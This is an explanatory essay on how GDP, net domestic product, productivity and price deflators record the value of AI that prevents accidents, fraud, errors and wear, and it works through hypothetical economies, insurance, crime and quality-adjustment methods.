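# Measuring AI's Economic Value When It Mainly Prevents Harm and Cuts Defensive Spending

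## What GDP and productivity statistics count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, plus some non-market output, such as state schooling, which statisticians value at cost. Governments and economists use GDP, and the productivity figures derived from it, to judge how much a new technology has added to an economy. The contribution of artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to measure this way because a good part of its value may come from preventing harm and reducing defensive spending.

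Suppose the AI system in a family car detects a stopped lorry before the driver does and brakes in time. The family avoids injury and a $4,000 repair bill. GDP would have included the repair as household spending, but the pain the family avoided has no price and is not counted. Considering only these effects, GDP is $4,000 lower than it would have been without the system.

The same puzzle arises wherever AI stops a fraud, catches an error or prevents a breakdown. If much of AI's value comes from preventing harm in this way, people could become much better off while GDP and productivity grow slowly. Both could also grow quickly, once the mechanics take other work and the family puts its $4,000 to other uses. Economists disagree about which is more likely, and about whether statisticians should change their figures, add new ones or do neither. Following the debate requires knowing what the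 current figures include.

### One total, reached three ways

The rules come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for compiling GDP. A two-firm economy shows how they work. A miller, who also grows the grain, sells flour to a baker for $40. The baker uses all of it to make bread, which households buy for $100. Sales total $140, but the price of the bread already includes the flour, so adding the two sales would count the flour twice.

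National accountants separate two kinds of spending. Intermediate spending is what a business buys and uses up in production, such as a baker's flour. Final spending is what households, governments, investors and foreigners buy, such as the bread, and it counts directly in GDP. A firm's value added is its sales minus its intermediate spending, and the firm pays wages and keeps a profit out of that amount.

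| | Sales | Intermediate spending | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | $40 | $0 | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| Baker | $100 | $40 | $60 | $45 | $15 |
| Whole economy | $140 | $40 | $100 | $75 | $25 |

GDP here is $100, whether a statistician adds up production (value added of $40 and $60), income (wages of $75 and profits of $25) or final spending ($100 on bread). The three agree because every dollar a household spends on bread either goes to a supplier or stays in the firm as wages or profit. In a real economy the statistician must also subtract imports from final spending and adjust for taxes and subsidies on products, but the identity still holds.

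The line between intermediate and final spending matters a great deal for measuring avoided harm, and it depends more on the buyer than on what is bought. The United Nations' *Chapter 1* (2008), the introduction to the 2008 edition of the SNA, classes ordinary maintenance and repairs by businesses as intermediate. Major improvements that raise a machine's capacity or lengthen its life are investment, and so final. A mechanic's repair of a household's car therefore counts as final spending, while the same repair to a baker's van is intermediate. The chapter acknowledges that repairs and improvements are hard to tell apart in practice.

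If a parent stays home for a month to nurse a child hurt in a crash, the nursing adds nothing to GDP, although the same work by a paid nurse would. The SNA leaves out most services that members of a household provide for one another.

### Real output and the deflator

GDP in the prices of the day is nominal GDP. Suppose that next year households pay $110 for their bread, and that each loaf costs 10% more. Nominal GDP has risen by a tenth, yet nobody has an extra slice. To separate quantities from prices, statisticians divide nominal output by a deflator, a price index that turns spending in current prices into real output:

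real output = nominal output ÷ deflator

Real GDP here is $110 ÷ 1.10, or $100, the same as before. When newspapers report economic growth, they nearly always mean growth in real GDP.

*National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934) summarised the estimates that Simon Kuznets prepared at the request of the US Senate during the Great Depression. The income the country produced fell 53%, from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932. Wholesale prices fell 32% over the same years, so simple division puts the real fall at about 30%. Kuznets gave a range of 30 to 40% because he thought wholesale prices had probably fallen further than prices in general, and he complained that no all-inclusive price index existed.

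Price indices are far better now, but a deflator still depends on judgements about what counts as the same product. If a new car costs $1,000 more because it brakes by itself, statisticians must decide how much of the $1,000 is a price increase and how much reflects a better car. Only the part counted as a price increase lowers real output for a given amount of spending.

### Productivity and net output

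Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If the miller and the baker need five hours between them to produce their $100, it is $20 an hour. It can rise because people have more equipment to work with, or because they have found a better way of working, and economists who study technology usually want to know about the better way. They look for it in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. The textbook formula is:

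TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

The weight α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In the bread economy profits are $25 out of $100, so α is 0.25. If real output grows by 4% in a year, with 4% more capital and 1% more hours, capital accounts for 1 point of the growth (0.25 × 4) and labour for 0.75 (0.75 × 1), which leaves TFP growth of 2.25%. Labour productivity grows by about 3%, faster than TFP because each hour of work has more equipment behind it. The weights are right only if wages and profits reflect what labour and capital each add to output, which is roughly true in competitive markets and less so elsewhere.

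Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, so it includes measurement errors as well as improvements in technique. It also misses any benefit that output does not count. If AI helps a bakery burn fewer loaves, the same flour and hours yield more bread, and measured TFP rises. But output does not count a broken leg that a passenger avoids, so TFP does not capture that benefit.

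Both measures normally start from a gross figure, with no deduction for wear and tear. Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus the capital used up in producing it. If the baker's oven loses $10 of its value in a year, GDP is $100 and NDP is $90. Kuznets's national income was already net, since it left out the raw materials and equipment used up in production. GDP later became the leading measure, partly because depreciation is hard to estimate. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, which opens the 2025 revision of the SNA, calls net measures "conceptually superior" and urges countries to publish NDP beside GDP. Its net measures also deduct the depletion of natural resources. The distinction matters for AI that keeps machines running longer, since replacing a worn-out machine adds to GDP but only offsets the loss of the old machine in NDP.

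### What national accountants claim for GDP

None of this is new to national accountants, who have warned against reading GDP as a measure of welfare for as long as they have published national totals.

In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette, who believed more federal spending would help end the Depression, obtained a Senate resolution ordering a report on national income. At the time, the government had little idea how the economy was doing or where money would do the most good, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). Simon Kuznets directed the resulting study, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32*, which went to the Senate in January 1934. In it he cautioned that the welfare of a nation could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (p. 7).

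Policy Research in Macroeconomics' essay *GDP* reproduces much of the reasoning around that sentence. Kuznets complained that users of the figures read their own notions of productivity or welfare into them, whatever the estimator had assumed. For example, they inferred that a 30% fall in real national income meant a 30% fall in the nation's productivity and welfare. Kuznets allowed that such statements could be true, but only with "a host of 'ifs'". His list of things missing from the total began with the unpaid work of family members.

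The System of National Accounts 2008 notes that GDP is often taken as a measure of welfare but says it is not intended as one, and points to conventions that "argue against the welfare interpretation of the accounts" (paragraph 1.75). It allows only that expenditure may be a reasonable lower bound on the welfare it brings (paragraph 1.77), which makes sense if people seldom pay more for a thing than it is worth to them.

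The System of National Accounts gives the example of a severe winter that coincides with an influenza epidemic. People buy more fuel, warm clothing and medical care, so real GDP may rise in a year when nearly everyone feels worse off. In the manual's account, the extra spending is not wasted, since people facing the cold and influenza are much better off with heating and medicine than without. The same applies to rebuilding after an earthquake, though the manual notes that the accounts leave open how welfare after the rebuilding compares with welfare had there been no earthquake. An avoided crash requires the same comparison in reverse, between what happened and a crash that national accounts do not record because it never occurred.

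The wording on GDP and well-being changed slightly for the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, published that year. A draft of paragraph 1.9 said that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being". In the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the editors proposed referring instead to "limitations" in using GDP that way. Paragraph 2.4 of a late draft of the new chapter, the United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, also uses the softer phrase and acknowledges that critics blame this use of GDP for poor policy. The change is one of tone, and the new edition keeps the basic framework of the old one. The target dates for countries to adopt it, 2029 to 2030, are only guidelines.

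GDP is still a good indicator of monetary economic activity, as Peter van de Ven (2018), then at the OECD, argued in *Measuring Economic Welfare*. He also suggested, only half jokingly, that statistical offices attach a health warning to their growth figures. Readers need some measure of welfare, and they use GDP because it is available. Dale Jorgenson (2017), in *Production and Welfare*, traced the widespread misuse of GDP to the lack of a welfare measure in the national accounts. A disclaimer in a manual does little to stop a finance minister or an AI investor from reading slow GDP growth as proof that a technology has brought little benefit.

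### Harm, repair and prevention

Defensive spending is economists' term for spending to prevent, repair or offset a harm. It includes much ordinary spending, such as crash repairs, door locks and a bank's fraud checks. It is easy to confuse this spending with the harm that prompts it.

Harm includes injuries, fear, stolen savings and weeks without electricity, and most of it never passes through a market. Spending to repair harm includes hospital bills, new bumpers and the hours bank clerks spend refunding customers. Spending to prevent harm includes airbags, locks, fraud checks and AI systems that brake cars.

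Harm, repair spending and prevention spending need not move together, and a repair bill is a poor measure of the harm behind it. A hospital may spend nothing on a driver who dies at the roadside and a great deal on one who survives with a shattered pelvis. AI can also change one of the three alone. Software that does the work of a bank's fraud investigators for half the money, and catches the same amount of fraud, lowers prevention spending but leaves customers' losses unchanged. A braking system that works lowers harm and repair spending, and raises prevention spending by the price of the system. Both are improvements, of different kinds, and an observer who sees only a fall in total defensive spending cannot tell which occurred.

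As a record of production, GDP is right to include defensive spending. A mechanic who straightens a bumper has provided a service that somebody wanted. Whether a measure of welfare should leave such work out is an old dispute. In a 1937 passage that appears in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, Kuznets wished for estimates that removed whatever was "dis-service rather than service", including armaments.

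Subtracting the repair bill would still leave out what the family gained by avoiding the crash. Economists call this kind of gain consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. A driver who would have paid $2,000 for the braking system and gets it for $500 has a surplus of $1,500, but GDP includes only the $500.

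## How an avoided accident, fraud or error enters the accounts

When AI prevents a crash, GDP may rise or stay the same, depending on whether a business or a household owns the vehicle. This is because the national accounts treat a business's repairs as intermediate spending and a household's repairs as final spending.

### A family's car and a delivery firm's van

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 workers each make one unit of goods or services a year, and every unit sells for $1. Fifty of them repair crashed vehicles, and the other 950 make things people want for their own sake, such as meals and haircuts. Then AI halves the number of crashes, so 25 mechanics can do all the repairs. The other 25 move to jobs where they make 25 more units of the things people want for their own sake. We assume for now that the AI costs nothing.

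If households own all the vehicles, the repairs are final consumption. GDP is 950 + 50 = 1,000 before the AI and 975 + 25 = 1,000 afterwards. If delivery firms own all the vehicles, the repairs are an input to deliveries, so statisticians subtract the repair bill from the firms' sales. GDP then rises from 950 to 975.

| | Households own the vehicles: before | After | Delivery firms own the vehicles: before | After |
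|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash repairs | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Things people want | 950 | 975 | 950 | 975 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 975 |
| GDP per worker | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.975 |

People end up with 2.6% more of the things they want whether delivery firms or households own the vehicles. If firms own them, real GDP, labour productivity and TFP also rise by 2.6%. If households own them, all three stay the same, because GDP already included the repairs, and other output of equal value has replaced them.

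Before the AI arrives, GDP is also 50 higher in the economy where households own the cars, although nobody there eats better. If AI ended crashes altogether, GDP would be 1,000 in both economies. That would be no growth in the economy of car-owning households and 5.3% growth in the other.

In the delivery economy the extra 25 first appears as profit, since the firms' repair bills have fallen. Competition may then push delivery prices down, so that nominal GDP rises by less than 25, but real GDP still reaches 975 if the deflator reflects the lower prices. These results assume that the mechanics find other work. If they stayed idle, GDP would fall to 975 in the household economy and stay at 950 in the delivery economy.

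### Repairs, write-offs and burst pipes

The 2025 edition of the SNA contains the detailed rules. Most countries still follow older rules, but the 2008 edition treats ordinary repairs in essentially the same way.

A late draft of the United Nations' *Use of income accounts* counts all repairs to a household's durable goods, including vehicles, as final consumption. If the owner does the work at home, only the materials count. A driver who fixes a bumper with $60 of parts adds $60 to GDP, while one who pays a garage $400 adds $400. The US accounts have a line for vehicle repairs, which FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures* shows back to 1929. It fell from $721 million that year to $358 million in 1932, presumably because of the Depression rather than safer driving. The line also covers routine maintenance, so it could not isolate the effect of fewer crashes today.

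A business's ordinary repairs are intermediate consumption, and the United Nations' *Production account* counts replacing a defective part as a repair too. If an owner uses a car partly for paid taxi trips, statisticians are supposed to split its purchase price in proportion to use and keep any business spending out of household consumption. Repairing the crash barrier the car hit is final spending by government if a government maintains the road and charges nothing for it, but it is one of a company's inputs if the company runs the road as a toll road.

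When a business replaces a van too badly damaged to repair, statisticians count the replacement as investment, which is final spending. They treat the normal, predictable amount of accidental damage to business assets as depreciation. If the 50 units in the delivery economy were replacement vans instead of repairs, GDP would be 1,000 both before and after the AI, while NDP would rise from 950 to 975. For business vehicles, NDP is therefore the same whether a crash leads to a repair or a write-off, but GDP is not. NDP doesn't help with a family's car, because the accounts treat the car as used up on the day the family buys it and so record no depreciation when it crashes.

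GDP and NDP both exclude exceptional losses. When an unusually severe hurricane destroys a port, national accountants record the loss in a separate account for other changes in the volume of assets. Rebuilding the port counts as investment, which adds to GDP. If AI flood forecasting lets crews save the port, GDP is lower because there is no rebuilding, and neither GDP nor NDP includes a gain for the saved port.

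Homes complicate the rule about who pays, because a family paying for a repair can count as either a producer or a consumer. National accountants treat homeowners as businesses that rent their homes to themselves, and they add an estimate of that rent to GDP. Repairs that a landlord would normally pay for are therefore inputs to the housing business, even when a family pays for them. If a leak detector saves the family a $1,000 bill for a burst pipe, the estimated rent stays the same, the family spends the $1,000 on something else and GDP rises. Minor repairs that a tenant would pay for are final consumption.

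### Injuries and deaths

Medical treatment is nearly always final spending. If an injured driver pays for surgery, it is household consumption. If the state pays, it is government consumption, which the accounts record as a benefit in kind to the patient. The exceptions are narrow. For example, first aid rooms and health checks that an employer provides because of the nature of the work are inputs to the employer's production.

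An avoided injury is therefore like an avoided repair to a family car. The surgeon operates on somebody else, and GDP stays the same. This is almost automatic in a public hospital, because the accounts measure its output by what its services cost. If its budget and staff stay the same, so does its recorded output at current prices, whichever patients it treats.

An injury also affects GDP through lost work. A driver with a broken leg may miss six weeks of work, and the employer may lose the driver's output for that time. Preventing the injury raises both hours worked and GDP, so GDP per hour barely changes.

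The accounts have no entry for pain, fear or grief. The 2008 United Nations manual lists health and family circumstances among the things that affect welfare, and describes an objective way to quantify them as hard to imagine. A death appears only through the work the person would have done and the goods they would have bought. When a retired passenger dies, the population falls by one and production hardly changes, so GDP per person rises, if anything.

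### Insurance, police and courts

Insurance moves large sums after a crash, but only a small part of them is production. Most of the premiums go back to policyholders as claims, which the accounts treat as redistribution. Output is what remains for the insurer:

output = premiums earned + income on reserves − adjusted claims

Insurers earn this income by investing premiums until claims fall due. National accountants credit it to the policyholders and treat it as an extra premium. For claims, they use a normal level, which they either estimate from past claims or calculate by adjusting actual claims for the funds the insurer sets aside for bad years. Otherwise, a bad storm could make an insurer's output negative.

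A motor insurer with premiums of $100 million, $5 million of income on reserves and normal claims of $80 million has an output of $25 million. If AI halves the claims to $40 million, and competition brings premiums down to $62 million and income on reserves to $3 million, output is still $25 million (62 + 3 − 40). Customers save $38 million in premiums, but this does not change GDP directly. GDP changes only if the insurer's margin does, for example because it needs fewer claims handlers.

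Timing can distort the figure. If claims halve before premiums come down, the formula gives 100 + 5 − 40, or $65 million. Measured spending on insurance services more than doubles, though customers have no more cover than before. This is a price increase, which a good deflator would remove from real GDP. Statisticians count the household share of the charge as final consumption and the business share as intermediate consumption.

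The accounts treat police and courts as collective services, value them at what they cost the government, and count the whole amount as final spending, even though firms benefit as well as households. A warehouse's security guard contributes only to the cost of what the warehouse sells. Suppose AI cameras make a burglary less likely. If the warehouse then needs one guard fewer, the guard's work elsewhere raises GDP. If the police need one officer fewer for burglaries, they will probably assign the officer to other crimes, and GDP stays the same because the police cost the same. Measured productivity also stays the same, even though the officer is now more useful.

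### Fraud and theft

A successful fraud usually moves money or goods from one person to another. It produces nothing, so the amount stolen is a poor guide to how GDP changes when AI prevents the fraud.

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a $500 phone. The shop has sold a phone and somebody is using it, so GDP correctly includes $500 of household consumption. If AI blocks the payment, the cardholder still has the $500 and spends it on something else, and GDP is the same. A United Nations paper on environmental accounts makes a similar point that illegally diverted water and electricity stay in the economy, where someone uses them. If the bank refunds the cardholder, it takes on the loss and may recover it through higher fees. Less fraud may then mean lower fees, which should show up as a fall in prices. The accounts don't record the hours the cardholder spends calling the bank.

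*Other changes in the volume of assets and liabilities*, part of the European Union's older accounting rules (*Council Regulation (EC) No 2223/96*, 1996), groups a severe act of crime with wars and natural disasters, outside production. Small, regular thefts from businesses do affect production, because statisticians subtract recurrent losses, even large ones, from stocks when they calculate output. *Changes in inventories (P.52)*, from the same rules, gives shoplifting as an example.

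Suppose a shop buys 100 jumpers at $10 each to sell at $15. The maker buys no inputs, so its value added is $1,000. Shoplifters take four jumpers and the shop sells the other 96 for $1,440, so its value added is $440 and the two firms together contribute $1,440 to GDP. If AI cameras prevent the theft, the shop sells all 100 for $1,500 and GDP is $60 higher. If only 96 customers want a jumper, the cameras let the shop order 96, the maker's workers have time to produce $40 of something else, and GDP is $40 higher.

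When the shop sells all 100 jumpers, the $60 overstates the gain to the country, because a hundred people get new jumpers with or without the cameras. The cameras change who gets them and replace four unrecorded thefts with four recorded sales. This benefits the shop and honest customers, who may get lower prices.

In invoice fraud, a criminal typically sends a firm a false bill or persuades it to pay a real one into the wrong account. Suppose a builder loses $20,000 to a bill for steel that never existed. Intermediate spending covers goods and services used in production. The builder used no steel, so in principle the loss does not belong in the production account. But the builder's books may show a $20,000 purchase, and statisticians who rely on them will then understate the builder's value added by $20,000. They will understate GDP by the same amount unless the criminal has declared a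 matching sale. Software that catches the false bill can therefore raise measured GDP by preventing this error.

The same fraud against a government can have the opposite effect. If a clinic bills a public health programme for operations it never performed, the payment is counted as final spending on medical care, and GDP is too high. Catching the clinic lowers measured GDP until the programme spends the money on real care.

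A claimant who hides a job and draws $5,000 in unemployment benefit has received a transfer from the government, just as an honest claimant would. Detecting the fraud therefore leaves GDP unchanged, apart from any difference in how the claimant and the government would spend the money. The investigators' work counts as government output, valued at cost, so if AI lets an agency halve its investigation team, recorded government output falls by half the team's cost until the money and staff go elsewhere.

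### Errors

Factory errors show up in GDP more reliably than almost any other harm. Say a firm buys $600 of steel to make 100 brackets, which sell for $10 each, and spoils ten of them. It sells the other 90 for $900, so its value added is $300. If an AI inspection system warns the operators when a machine drifts out of alignment, and only five brackets are spoiled, sales rise to $950 and value added to $350. The firm uses the same labor and steel, so both GDP and productivity go up. Preventing errors that spoil materials before production starts also raises value added, because statisticians count regular losses of materials as part of the firm's intermediate spending.

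If a defective washing machine breaks down under warranty, the manufacturer pays for the repair, which counts as an input. After the warranty ends, the household pays and the same repair counts as household consumption. More reliable products raise other measurement problems.

The accounts treat work on software faults differently depending on whether the system is already in use or still being written. When a bank's programmers fix a fault in an existing system, their work appears only as part of the cost of banking. If AI finds the fault before it does any damage, the programmers can do other work and GDP rises. A system still being written counts as investment, and because it has no market price, statisticians value it at what it cost to produce. Halving the testing time therefore makes the new system look like a smaller investment, even if it works better. A price index that allowed for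 the faster work would make up the difference in real terms, but such an index is hard to build for software that nobody sells. The accounts do not record the time customers lose when an outage keeps them from their money.

The effect of a medical mistake on GDP depends on how the hospital earns its money. A patient who gets the wrong dose may need four more days in the hospital.

- If the hospital bills the patient, an insurer or the state for the extra days, they are final spending. Preventing the mistake leaves GDP unchanged once the staff treat someone else.
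- If a private hospital receives a fixed fee per patient, the extra drugs are inputs and the extra nursing brings in no revenue. Preventing the mistake lets the same staff treat more paying patients, which raises GDP and productivity.
- If a public hospital works to a fixed budget, its output at cost is the same with or without the mistake. Real output rises only if the statistics office counts the patients treated instead of the money spent.

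### Paying for the AI

So far the example has assumed that the AI is free. Suppose instead that 10 of the 25 former mechanics go to work for the company that supplies it, and the other 15 make things people want.

If households subscribe to the AI, their spending on it is final consumption, like the repairs it replaces, and GDP is again 1,000 (965 + 25 + 10). If delivery firms subscribe, the cost is intermediate spending, as licence fees and bought-in services are, and GDP is 965, a gain of 15 instead of 25. An imported service gives the same totals if the country pays for it by exporting 10 units of what it makes.

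A delivery firm might instead buy the system and use it for several years. Software of that kind is an asset, so the purchase counts as investment and GDP in the year of purchase is 975. NDP deducts the 10 over the years as the software goes out of date. Two firms that use identical systems can therefore report different value added because one rents and the other owns. Automatic braking built into a vehicle also counts as final spending because its price is part of the vehicle's price, which is consumption for a family's car and investment for a firm's van.

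The AI could also cost more than the repairs it prevents. If it took 40 workers to supply the AI by subscription, only 935 would be left to make other things. GDP would stay at 1,000 in the household economy and fall from 950 to 935 in the delivery economy. The purchase could still be a good one, even though GDP would rise in neither economy, because half as many people would get hurt.

The table below compares the main cases. It assumes that freed workers move to other jobs and leaves out the cost of the AI.

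| Harm | Payer | Entry before | Entry after | Effect on GDP | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged car | Household | Repair is final consumption | Smaller repair bill, more other consumption | None | None |
| Damaged van | Delivery firm | Repair is an input | Smaller input, more final output | Rises | Rises |
| Van beyond repair | Delivery firm | Depreciation, and a new van as investment | Less of both, more other output | None, but NDP rises | None on the usual gross measure |
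| Burst pipe at home | Owner-occupier | Repair is an input to housing | Smaller input, more other consumption | Rises | Rises |
| Treatment of an injury | Patient, insurer or state | Final spending | Staff treat other patients | None | None |
| Working time lost to injury | Worker and employer | Fewer hours, less output | More hours, more output | Rises | Little change per hour |
| Pain and grief | Victims and families | No entry | No entry | None | None |
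| Police time | Government | Final spending, at cost | Same cost, other crimes | None | None |
| Card fraud | Cardholder or bank | Money moves to the thief | Cardholder spends it | None directly | None directly |
| Shoplifting | Shop | Loss of stock reduces output | Higher output | Rises | Rises |
| False invoice | Firm | Outside production, but may pass as an input | No loss | None in principle; may rise if the books were wrong | Same as GDP |
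| Benefit fraud | Government | Transfer to claimant | Smaller transfer | None directly | None directly |
| Factory scrap | Manufacturer | Wasted inputs, lost sales | More sales from the same inputs | Rises | Rises |
| Fault in a working system | Firm | Staff time with no separate output | Staff do other work | Rises | Rises |
| Medical mistake, extra days billed | Patient, insurer or state | Final spending | Staff treat other patients | None | None |
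| Medical mistake, fixed fee | Private hospital | Extra inputs and unpaid work | More paying patients | Rises | Rises |

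## Goods that last longer or fail less often

AI can also prevent harm by making products last longer, either by helping engineers design them better or by alerting owners when service is due. Owners then spend less on replacements. A new car or machine counts as final spending whether a household or a business buys it, so who pays matters less here than it did for repairs. The deflator matters much more, because statisticians have to decide how much output one longer-lasting product represents.

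### A tyre that lasts twice as long

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year, GDP is $100 million. Forty of the workers make 40,000 tyres a year for family cars. The tyres sell for $100 each and last four years. The manufacturer then uses AI to find a rubber compound that makes tyres last eight years, and still charges $100. Once sales settle, drivers need only 20,000 tyres a year, and twenty tyre workers move to jobs where they make $2 million of other goods a year.

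Spending at current prices is still $100 million. Real GDP depends on whether statisticians count each new tyre as one old tyre or two.

| | Before | After, counted as two old tyres | After, counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres sold | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Tyre price index | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Real tyre output | $4m | $4m | $2m |
| Other real output | $96m | $98m | $98m |
| Real GDP | $100m | $102m | $100m |
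| Real GDP per worker | $100,000 | $102,000 | $100,000 |

The 2% gain is correct because drivers have as many usable tyres as before and the country has $2 million more of everything else. Without the adjustment, the tyre industry's output appears to halve and productivity appears not to rise.

Counting the new tyre as two old ones slightly overstates its value, because a driver who buys two old tyres pays for the second one four years later. At 5% interest, $100 due in four years is worth about $82 today, so the new tyre is worth about 1.8 old ones, plus a saved trip to the garage. It is worth less to someone who plans to scrap the car in five years.

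The principle behind the adjustment is not in dispute. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter for its manual on consumer prices, tells statisticians to treat a change in quality as a change in volume. In its example, two units of a new product do the work of three old ones, so if the price per unit is the same, the true price has fallen by a third. Similarly, if a $120 tyre lasts twice as long as the $100 tyre it replaces, the true price has fallen by 40%. The chapter also warns that statisticians cannot always observe or quantify reliability, which makes the adjustment hard to apply.

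### How statisticians adjust for quality

Price collectors try to avoid the problem by pricing the same product in the same shop every month, which statisticians call the matched-model method. This works until the shop stops selling the product and the collector has to choose a replacement. An analyst then has three options under the rules in *Consumer Price Index*, part of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods.

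- Direct comparison treats the two products as the same. If an eight-year tyre at $100 replaces a four-year tyre at $100, the index does not move.
- Direct quality adjustment puts a money value on the difference and adds it to the old product's price before comparing.
- Imputation assumes that the price moved in line with the prices of similar products.

Britain's Office for National Statistics uses the same three methods. It illustrates imputation with a new product priced at £14.99, in a category where other prices have risen 8.34% since January. Statisticians give the product a notional January price of £13.84, so its introduction doesn't affect the index that month. Imputation would therefore not count the eight-year tyre's longer life. If other tyres had gone up 2%, the eight-year tyre would enter the index as another 2% rise.

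The remaining method is direct adjustment, which is simplest when a product's size changes. When a 50p chocolate bar shrinks from 85g to 80g, the Office for National Statistics cuts its base price to 47p. The same calculation would work for the number of years a tyre lasts, but nobody can measure that in a shop as they can weight.

For manufactured goods, analysts often value an improvement by what it cost the maker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) gives the example of a nail maker that starts coating its nails against rust and raises the price from $1.25 to $2.00. The coating adds 50 cents to the cost of a nail, so the agency subtracts 50 cents from the new price and records a rise of 20% instead of 60%, without considering how much longer the nail lasts.

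The CPI adjusts car prices the same way, but adds the dealer's margin to the value of the new features. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, a car's retail price rises 3.6% between model years, from $33,550 to $34,750. The new model has a nine-speed gearbox, keyless entry and a smartphone connection, which the maker values at $908 in total. The dealer's margin brings that to about $981, which reduces the recorded price rise to 0.6%.

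The other main technique is hedonic regression, which uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. The Office for National Statistics uses it for laptops, desktop computers, tablets, smartphones and smartwatches. In its worked example, a £550 desktop with a faster processor replaces a £475 one. The regression predicts a price of £480.87 for the old machine and £569.35 for the new one, so statisticians treat the new one as 18% better. After that adjustment, the price has fallen by 2.2%, although the sticker price rose by 15.8%.

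### Where a longer life counts

Hedonic regression can value a product's longer life only if buyers can see it and sellers charge for it. Warranties are the usual proxy. In the US model for desktop computers, a three-year warranty with next-day on-site repairs added $164 to the price, compared with a one-year warranty, and a four-hour repair service added $358. Those figures come close to a market price for avoiding downtime.

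Cookers are a less convincing case. The price model in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Adjustment in the CPI* factsheet on cookers includes warranty length. If the model measures warranties in years, an extra year is associated with a price about 42% higher for electric cookers and 17% higher for gas ones. Few people would pay that much for a year's cover. Expensive brands probably tend to offer longer warranties, so the warranty estimate includes some of the brand's premium. If a maker doubled the working life of its cookers without changing the warranty, there would be no adjustment for the improvement.

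Cars are the best-covered product. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' vehicle guidelines, analysts adjust prices for changes in length of service, durability and need for repairs, and count a longer warranty as an improvement. A sample form values an extension from three years to four, with nearly double the mileage, at $124. But that figure is the maker's cost, which is lower for a car that seldom breaks down. Statisticians therefore record a smaller improvement when the maker of a more reliable car extends its warranty.

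Under the guidelines, when new technology makes a car recognisably better at no extra cost, the agency also leaves the gain out of its adjustment. This rule matters a great deal for AI. Analysts also normally ignore changes worth less than $5. If the new rubber compound adds $1 to the cost of each tyre, a new car's four tyres add only $4, so the change would probably not count, even though it saves the owner a $400 set of tyres.

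Tyres that drivers buy separately get even less adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of adjustment methods, last updated in August 2025, shows "none" for many durable goods. Analysts can still impute a price when a replacement is plainly different, but they have no standard way to value a longer life.

| Product | US method for consumer prices | What happens to a longer life |
|---|---|---|
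| New cars | Maker's cost | Counts if it costs the maker more |
| Cookers | Hedonic regression | Counts if the warranty lengthens |
| Washing machines | Hedonic regression | Counts only if it shows up in a priced feature |
| Tyres and car parts | None | No standard adjustment |
| Furniture and lamps | None | No standard adjustment |
| Computer software | None | No standard adjustment |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics concentrated on capacity, water levels, wash temperatures, dispensers and energy saving when it chose which washing machine features to price.

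Real tyres have also improved, though more slowly than in the example. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet put the gain in tyre life at 10% over the decade to about 2014, or roughly 1% a year. A price index that doesn't account for this gain will understate the growth of real tyre output by about one percentage point a year.

AI may widen the gap, because much of it gets better without costing more. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that AI services can improve substantially through use and fine-tuning while their price stays the same, and that deflators based on stable products or observable costs don't capture this well. They are writing about AI services, but the argument applies equally to a tyre or a washing machine that AI has improved without raising its price.

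Hulten and Nakamura (2021), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, propose measuring goods by the resources used to make them, rather than fixing this in the deflator. They would count costless improvements separately, as a gain in how well consumers turn goods into well-being. On their approach, the tyre industry's output does halve, and the benefit to drivers is counted in a wider total alongside it.

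### Household goods and business machines

The accounts treat household durables as used up when bought, so they record the gain at the wrong time even when the deflator is right. In the tyre economy, a quarter of all tyres wear out each year. For the first four years after the new compound arrives, drivers still buy 40,000 tyres a year, because the old ones are still wearing out. Statisticians who count each new tyre as two old ones record $8 million of real tyre output, and real GDP jumps to $104 million. Over the next four years no tyres wear out, and GDP falls back to $100 million. But people have more of other things in these later years, because all 40 tyre workers are now making them. The eight-year average of $102 million is correct. In practice drivers cover different distances, so the swings would be smoother.

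Business equipment is different because it counts as investment and then loses value each year. Suppose firms in another economy of the same size run 500 machines that cost $100,000 each and last ten years. They replace 50 a year, which costs $5 million and employs 50 workers. AI-guided maintenance then gradually extends each machine's life to 12.5 years, so firms replace only 40 a year. The ten workers no longer needed make $1 million of consumer goods instead.

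Statisticians estimate depreciation from assumed service lives, since they cannot inspect every machine. If they go on assuming ten years, the figures change like this:

| $ million | Before | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 95 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Gross investment | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Depreciation | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| NDP | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 96.0 |

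GDP doesn't change, while NDP eventually rises by the full gain of $1 million. The rise is delayed because depreciation still reflects the machines that firms bought in earlier years. If statisticians had known the new service life at once and revalued the machines to match, NDP would have risen to $96 million in the first year. If the ten workers found no other work, GDP would drop to $99 million and stay there, while NDP would dip and then return to $95 million.

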